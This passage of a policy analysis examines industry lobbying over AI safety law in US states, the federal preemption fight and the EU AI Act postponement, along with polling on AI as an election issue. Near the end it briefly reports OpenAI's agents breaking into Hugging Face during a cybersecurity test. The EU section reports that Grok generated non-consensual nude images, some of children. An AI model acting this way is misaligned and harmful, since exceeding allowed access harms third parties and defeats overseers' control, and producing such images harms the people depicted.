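Colorado's 2024 Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required developers and the companies that use their systems (deployers) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and it was due to take effect in February 2026.

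Business associations spent the next two years asking for changes or more time. In August 2025 legislators tried to negotiate a rewrite, but the talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability. The legislature then moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Firms that disagreed about what the law should contain could all accept a postponement, much like the divided scooter firms in the earlier example.

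In the spring of 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department challenged the Act in court. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version mostly requires notices. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with an automated system, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and let people ask for a human review. The law firm Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), written shortly before Polis signed, lists risk-management programmes, extensive risk assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements the bill removed.

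Deployers in Colorado therefore never had to comply with the original duties. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but the postponement mattered as well. If the Act had taken effect in February, companies would already have paid for their first risk assessments, and dropping the requirement would have saved them less.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, did much to block AI bills that business associations opposed. He threatened to veto bills in 2024 and 2025, and both died after passing the Senate. In 2025, senators had tried to satisfy him by removing a ban on algorithmic discrimination. Senator Gary Winfield voted for the weakened bill but complained that it had "a glaring hole in it", according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*.

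In 2026 the sponsors gave up the single framework for high-risk AI and combined narrower rules with measures on innovation and training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. They also added protections for young people on social media and a programme for testing products under lighter rules, both of which Lamont wanted. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026).

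The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it on 7 May. Another technology association, NetChoice (2026), had asked for a veto the day before, arguing that the bill's disclosure rules forced companies to speak in breach of the First Amendment. By then Lamont's spokesperson had said the governor looked forward to signing the bill, and both chambers had passed it by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The letters had almost no chance of success, but they took little effort and put the constitutional objections on record. Lamont signed the bill in late May.

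The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), the state's peak association, got more by bargaining over the text. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), CBIA takes credit for limits on what employers must disclose, protection for trade secrets, and enforcement by the attorney general instead of private lawsuits. It also says it helped confine the new whistleblower rules to frontier developers. Associations have reason to exaggerate their successes to members, but the final text is consistent with this account. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, note that the rules on AI in hiring require disclosure but no risk assessments.

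CBIA still lost several points. Employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, and minors can sue over harmful chatbots. The lead times are fairly generous, since the hiring rules cover systems that employers deploy from October 2027 and the last provisions take effect in January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

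### The state results side by side

| State | Stricter version | What became law | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047: audits, shutdown ability, liability for mass harm | SB 53: published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | About a year later |
| New York | RAISE Act as passed: ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk, fines up to $30 million | No such ban, fines up to $3 million | Applies from January 2027 |
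| Colorado | 2024 Act: duty of care, risk assessments | Notices, explanations, human review | Postponed, then replaced before it applied |
| Connecticut | 2024 and 2025 bills: one framework for high-risk AI | SB 5: narrower rules for hiring tools, chatbots and frontier developers | Starts between October 2026 and January 2028 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, also finds that up to June 2026 the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

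Lobbying is one explanation for laws that copy companies' voluntary practices. Another is that legislators with little technical staff found copying easier than inventing something better. Either way, under such a law a company can no longer quietly drop a practice when a competitor does.

In all four states, the governor's veto was the most important check on AI safety bills. Legislatures passed strict bills by comfortable margins, and the associations then needed to persuade only the governor. In Connecticut, they lost that advantage once the sponsors had negotiated with Governor Lamont themselves.

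### The attempt to block state laws

Winning concessions state by state is slow and expensive. If a national law overrode state laws, which is called preemption, an association could win in every state at once.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Few voters were likely to notice it there, and the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that his wording still banned state rules outright and probably put at risk all $42.5 billion of the broadband programme, not just the $500 million that the bill added.

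State attorneys general from both parties, a group of Republican governors and child-safety organisations campaigned against the ban. Cruz agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians, but she soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted that way once he knew he had lost.

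Business associations usually benefit from the points at which a bill can be blocked and from the advantage of defending existing policy. But industry needs Congress to act to preempt state AI laws, so both protected the states instead.

Supporters of a ban on state enforcement of AI laws tried again that autumn. The Chamber was among those that wanted to use the annual defence bill or an executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new wording in November. They dropped the wording from the defence bill in December.

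President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws would also lose access to part of the broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order could still work without that authority, because a state that expects a lawsuit may back down first. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that the administration directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

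In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, invited comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already invalid where they conflict with federal rules. By late November none of these moves had led to a statute.

### From a moratorium to a floor

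The proposals in Congress have changed a great deal since 2025. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI, released a draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

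ITI praised the 269-page draft of the federal AI bill. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that days earlier the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of meetings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. Several of the aides worked for the committee and members that would handle AI bills. The trip is good evidence of access to congressional staff, but the draft came out four days after the aides returned, so most of it must have existed before they left.

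On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts them into three tiers according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained such a model | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
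| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously |

The spending figures cover the previous three years. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order.

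In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The laws named in the summary are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their ordinary laws, rules for deployers, laws protecting minors and rules for their own purchasing.

The FRONTIER Act is a much worse deal for industry than the 2025 moratorium, and it is stricter than the state laws it would displace. If a large developer broke its own safety framework for 30 days, California could fine it up to $1 million for the violation, while the federal maximum would be $30 million.

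On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a further change, to "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, ordinary preemption would make ten days the rule everywhere. Under a floor, California's usual 15-day deadline would shorten to ten days, but New York's 72-hour deadline would stand. A developer that sells the same model nationwide would still have to meet New York's deadline.

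| Proposal | What happens to state laws | What industry would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws become unenforceable | Relief for developers and deployers, with almost no federal duties |
| Executive order, December 2025 | They stand, but states risk lawsuits and lost funds | More cautious legislatures, no legal certainty |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress replaces them with a light national standard | Uniform rules at low cost, if Congress agrees |
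| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those on model development lapse for three years | Temporary uniformity for developers, in return for audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those on three frontier-safety subjects give way | One set of frontier rules, stricter than the state ones |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 version | Stricter ones survive | A common minimum, but no limit on what states can add |

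Deciding which law is stricter may also be hard. A state law could set a shorter deadline than the federal one but define an incident more narrowly, and the November summary came out before the full text. Companies could end up in court over the question.

Nobody can be sure why industry's position weakened. The safety groups that attacked the June draft clearly influenced the terms of debate. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn state protections into "a federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's state. Serious AI incidents followed over the summer, and an election then gave Democrats the House from January 2027. Industry might have done better to accept the five-year compromise in 2025, although Cruz and Blackburn may not have had the votes for it.

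Industry has not lost on the timing of federal AI law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to postpone the recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But the longer Congress goes without passing a federal law, the more time states have to pass their own.

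### The associations' case for one national rule

The associations argue that 50 different sets of rules raise costs without making anyone safer. The Chamber's fullest recent statement is its testimony on a package of New York City bills, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. In it, Tomkowitz (2026) warned that the package would create conflicting obligations and cover ordinary customer-service software. He objected to bills that would require firms to meet standards the city had not yet written. He also opposed letting private citizens sue and paying bounties to whistleblowers, but supported protecting employees who report genuine dangers. He suggested that the city might not need its own bills because the state had just enacted the RAISE Act, an example of how a weakened state law can be used to argue against a stronger local one.

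The complaint about unwritten standards is a good one, since a firm cannot budget for a test that does not exist. The complaint about conflicting state laws is stronger for deployers than for frontier developers. Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and a frontier developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies both New York and California. The state laws for frontier developers have also become more alike, partly because New York copied California. A deployer with staff in several states, however, may need a different notice and appeals process in each, and the legal work costs a small firm about as much as a large one.

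CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, with roughly $39 billion coming from cheaper government purchasing and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

The second figure assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that preemption would speed it up, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that the gains would be taxable. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in extra revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output over the decade. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. A separate CCIA calculation by Wagener arrived at up to $269 billion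 over ten years, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. CCIA's two estimates of the tax gain differ by a factor of nearly three, so the total is too uncertain to settle an argument.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies have to track most of the others in case they pass. But the laws cover subjects from deepfakes to data privacy, and many impose no requirements on most firms.

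The $600 billion figure also applies to the broad preemption that Congress was considering in November 2025, not to the FRONTIER Act, which would not preempt laws on the use of AI. A bank or hospital worried about hiring rules like Connecticut's would gain almost nothing from that bill, so it offers the Chamber's members much less than it offers a few developers. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

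### Divisions among companies

AI developers disagree about safety law. Anthropic backed SB 53 while associations opposed it, and OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European commitments as already compliant. A developer that already publishes a safety framework can gain when the law requires its rivals to publish one, like the car-seat maker that already ran its own side-impact tests. Anthropic also says it thinks the risks are serious, and that motive is hard to separate from the commercial one.

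The same companies can still cooperate on other subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. So an association's position on data centres may fairly represent its members' views, while its silence on frontier safety may mean they disagree with each other.

The disagreement has spread to elections. Leading the Future is a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It made Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, its main target when he ran for Congress, and planned to spend millions of dollars against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. When firms oppose each other this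 openly, an association that includes both sides has little to contribute.

Groups other than the developers are also divided over the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, although ITI had welcomed the draft. The Institute for Law & AI joked that it was a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute, a research group, wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

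### The White House Accord

While Congress argued, the companies made voluntary commitments directly to the president. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

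The Accord is faster than any of the federal bills and covers some of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on outside auditors. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, might fall outside a law that covered only developers of very large models. But no statute sets a fine for missing the Accord's deadlines, a company can leave, and a later president can lose interest. Companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards are due in February. The auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but they will not yet have common standards to judge it by.

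Safety and consumer groups had anticipated this kind of arrangement. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor.

An association can cite the Accord as proof that a law is unnecessary, much as carmakers once preferred a voluntary code. Supporters of a law can reply that companies with auditors already in place would pay little extra to comply with one. Which side prevails may depend on whether the six companies meet the December deadline and whether anyone outside the White House can check.

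## How did industry get parts of the EU AI Act postponed?

The European Union has had a general AI safety law, the AI Act, since 2024. In July 2026, days before the first of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into realistic nude images, and gave companies about four months to comply. Businesses had campaigned openly for the delay, so there is much better evidence of what they wanted than there is for Brazil's rule on stability control.

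### A timetable that depended on technical standards

The AI Act, like Brazil's AI bill, sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and concentrates its duties on high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep the systems under human oversight. High-risk systems make up an estimated 10–15% of all AI, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

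The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
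| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Act sets general duties for high-risk systems. It requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, for example, but does not say how much bias a hiring tool may have. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Authorities presume that a company that follows these standards complies with the law. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to show another way that its product complies.

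In 2021 two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In 2023 the Commission asked it to deliver standards supporting the future Act in 2025, but they were late. *AI omnibus* (2026), a February position paper from the digital industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, predicted that only a few would be ready by the middle of the year and that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027.

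Governments were also late in naming their enforcement authorities, which they were supposed to do by August 2025. When the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, asked the Commission for a delay, it counted only eight of 27 countries that had named theirs.

### What business wanted before the Act existed

In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI. Political scientists later analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, organisations from outside the EU and anyone who did not identify themselves. About 40% of the 505 came from companies and business associations. Respondents rated six concerns about AI and six possible mandatory requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

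| Average rating | Business | Academic institutions | NGOs | Others, such as unions and public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about AI | 3.92 | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| Mandatory requirements | 4.18 | 4.54 | 4.72 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Technology firms seemed less worried than other firms, but they supported the requirements about as much.

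The respondents chose to take part, and supporting a rule that existed only in outline placed no burden on them. The analysis also covers what the rules should require, not when they should start. A firm that favoured record-keeping in 2020 could therefore ask for two more years in 2025 without contradicting itself, which makes delay easier to ask for than repeal.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

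Governments raised the idea of a pause before most European companies did in public. At a ministers' meeting in early June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic asked for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Poland the same week, in a post by Helzer and Torres (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that Poland wanted to postpone the AI Act by the same method the EU had recently used for some of its corporate sustainability rules.

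Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* that the idea was also gaining support in Germany. Later that month, CCIA's European arm asked EU leaders for a pause.

On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies, forums and associations published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in implementing the AI Act. Until then, the lobbying had come mainly from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa and the French AI developer Mistral, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* also lists Mercedes-Benz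 and BNP Paribas. European governments probably give more weight to a warning about competitiveness from companies like these than from Meta.

The signatories wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. They said it would allow time "for further simplification of the new rules" (Euronews, 2025), so they were open about hoping to use the delay to change the Act's requirements.

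The Commission refused the next day. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025 as planned. Privacy and consumer groups also opposed any weakening of the law, saying in a statement that simplification should "build on hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

Less than five months after refusing a delay, the Commission proposed one itself. The standards were still not ready, and governments and both large and small companies were asking for a delay. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Lobbying budgets don't settle the question, because they cover every digital law, not just the AI Act. The technology industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl that TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side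 of Atlantic* (2026) reported.

### From proposal to law in eight months

On 19 November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to several digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation. Legislators separated the AI part from the rest so that they could pass it before 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

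DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to pass the delay quickly as a separate measure, then take its time over changes to the content. It reasoned that legislators who had to finish by August would not stop to consider deeper cuts. Unusually, the deadline worked against the side that wanted a delay, because industry could not hold out for a better text without risking the postponement.

The table compares industry's main requests with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

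| What industry asked for | What the amendment did |
|---|---|
| A two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Delayed high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products, and left the duties for general-purpose models in force |
| Fixed new dates, with no power for the Commission to bring them forward | Fixed the dates |
| Sector laws, instead of the AI Act, for AI in all regulated products | Moved only machinery, and let the Commission remove duplicate duties for other products |
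| Twelve months' grace on transparency duties, for users of AI systems as well as providers | Gave four months, only for marking AI-generated content and only to providers with systems already on sale |
| No registration of systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk | Kept registration, with a shorter form |

Industry was more successful at delaying the rules than at weakening them, but it did win some substantive changes. AI in machines will now fall under the EU's machinery law, a change that was not in the Commission's original plan. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into that law by August 2028. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users or improves performance. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure it.

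Some companies may benefit most from how the new dates combine with an older exemption. If a provider sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and first goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the original timetable. Under the new one, the company can sell it to private employers for years without complying. The 16-month delay therefore creates an open-ended exemption for systems that reach the market during those months. Because companies update AI software often, how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on how strictly regulators judge what counts as a significant change.

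### A ban in the same amendment

The amendment bans the sale and use of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's telecoms regulator.

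The Commission's proposal had contained no such ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs people had posted. The resulting pictures appeared publicly on the site, and some showed children. Several governments protested, and in late January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X. Legislators added the ban to the omnibus over the following months.

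The amendment's preamble cites the "widespread use" of such systems and does not mention Grok, so the link rests on suggestive timing. Nudification apps had existed since at least 2019, but the EU did not ban them when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. As with the Snowden revelations and the EU's data protection law, the scandal brought both public attention and new evidence of harm. A free tool on a major social network could reach far more victims than an obscure app.

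The ban also cost most firms little. Banks and carmakers have no interest in nudification, and large AI developers already try to block it. The duties for high-risk systems would have cost thousands of employers, manufacturers and software companies money. The ban and the postponed duties therefore differ both in how much public attention they drew and in how many firms had a reason to object, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor explains the different outcomes.

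A less prominent part of the amendment concerns the duty to mark AI-generated content, which affects every company that offers an image or text generator. DIGITALEUROPE asked for more time to comply. The Commission proposed a six-month grace period, but legislators cut it to four months. The rule imposed costs and met opposition, but it also concerned fake images, which the Grok scandal had put in the news. This fits the salience explanation, although two months is a small difference.

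The Commission had proposed to drop the duty to register systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and DIGITALEUROPE welcomed this, but legislators kept the duty. Industry lost this point even though hardly any voters can have been following the contents of an EU database. Presumably it lost because someone in Parliament or the Council cared about the duty.

I think attention explains why the ban arrived in 2026 rather than earlier, while the ban's low cost explains why it met so little resistance.

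### Did industry help to cause the delay?

Defenders of the postponement argue that companies could not meet duties that nobody had yet defined. The Commission accepted much of this. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "aware and concerned" about the late standards and had urged the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to act. Small firms had the strongest case, since they cannot afford to guess at compliance and then rebuild a product. The EU also delayed only the duties to which this argument applied. Duties for general-purpose models, whose developers could follow a code of practice instead of standards, went ahead.

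The EU did not have to wait for the late standards. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that it should use such specifications for politically contested digital products (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). Legislators were also willing to ban image generators that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, with four months' notice and no standard to define those words. That duty is much narrower than managing every risk of a hiring system.

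Critics go further and say that industry benefited from a delay it had helped to cause. They point first to the membership of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%, while 13 came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. At least two members worked for DIGITALEUROPE, which later cited the late standards as the reason for a postponement.

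These numbers are uncertain. Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the names on LinkedIn, where people from companies may be more likely to advertise their work, and the Commission says the committee has more than 200 experts. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ partly because consultants can describe themselves as independent. Neither count covers who does the work. One official on a national AI standards committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the subject and at most five write the text.

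The best evidence that companies slowed the work comes from a dispute over one standard. Large technology firms wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Others on the committee objected that it covers how an organisation is run, whereas the Act covers products. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission later ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, partly because its concept of "risk" differs from that of the Act, which is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

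The evidence suggests that industry caused part of the delay, but probably not in order to win a postponement. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that companies were stalling on purpose. A more ordinary explanation is that a company selling worldwide would rather follow one standard than two. The dispute also began well before the public campaign for a pause.

Other causes had little to do with companies. Nobody had written harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before, and the Commission found problems in the drafts when it reviewed them all in February 2025. Companies also did not control how quickly governments appointed their authorities.

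Outsiders cannot check much of this, because JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or the names of its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

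The fixed dates may reduce companies' incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started early once the standards were ready, so companies on the standards committee, JTC 21, would have gained from finishing late. DIGITALEUROPE opposed that mechanism because firms needed certainty and about a year to adapt to a new standard. Its success also removed a reason for its own members to go slowly, though they could still hope for another postponement. JTC 21 adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but it will not be clear whether the committee keeps to them until closer to December 2027.

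## What does the research predict for AI safety law as attention rises or falls?

Business tends to do best when few people are watching a rule and no organised group opposes it. A forecast for AI safety law therefore needs an estimate of how closely the public is watching AI. In recent polls, nearly all of them American, the share of voters who treat AI as a leading issue ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on the question.

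### How much attention AI gets

Days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, looked at two polls that asked voters to name a single issue. In the New York Times/Siena poll, where voters could give any answer, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. AI ranked joint 19th, and the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% of voters picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

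It is hard to tell whether 3% was a rise, because when Ipsos (2026) asked the same question in August, its list of 14 problems did not include AI.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), however, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on similar exit polling.

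Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Suppose that voters rate ten issues one at a time and each voter calls six of them major. The average issue then scores 60%, so 56% would be slightly below average. If the same voters had to choose one top issue, the average issue would score only 10%. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, which many people connect with their electricity bills.

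Many people are concerned about AI, but few rank it as their top issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Of all adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest did not clearly favour either one.

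### Jobs and data centres come before catastrophe

People are nearly as likely to say they worry about catastrophic risk as about jobs. In the same September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. A professor commenting on the results said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

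The gap appears in how people act on their worries. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Local ballots in November carried 41 measures on data centres, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts only one that went the industry's way. No ballot included a measure on audits of frontier models.

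Jobs are also a personal concern. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

Interviews in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) give some idea of why catastrophic risk moves fewer people to act. A truck driver in Minnesota could picture self-driving trucks replacing him on a particular motorway, and a science teacher in Utah talked about protecting children and teenagers. When the driver discussed humans losing control of AI, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do about it.

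Campaigns mostly followed the same order. Hashim and colleagues report that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its published guidance for almost half of the key races, and particularly emphasised tax breaks for data-centre developers. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but it seems to have been unusual.

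Much of the public attention to a frontier safety law therefore comes from people who are mainly angry about something else. Politicians can respond to that anger without addressing the safety of the models.

### What the incidents and the elections changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By September, the heads of several AI companies were publicly asking for more government oversight, and Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI. That month, International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four people said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI development would be good. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks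 Seriously* (2026) reported an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

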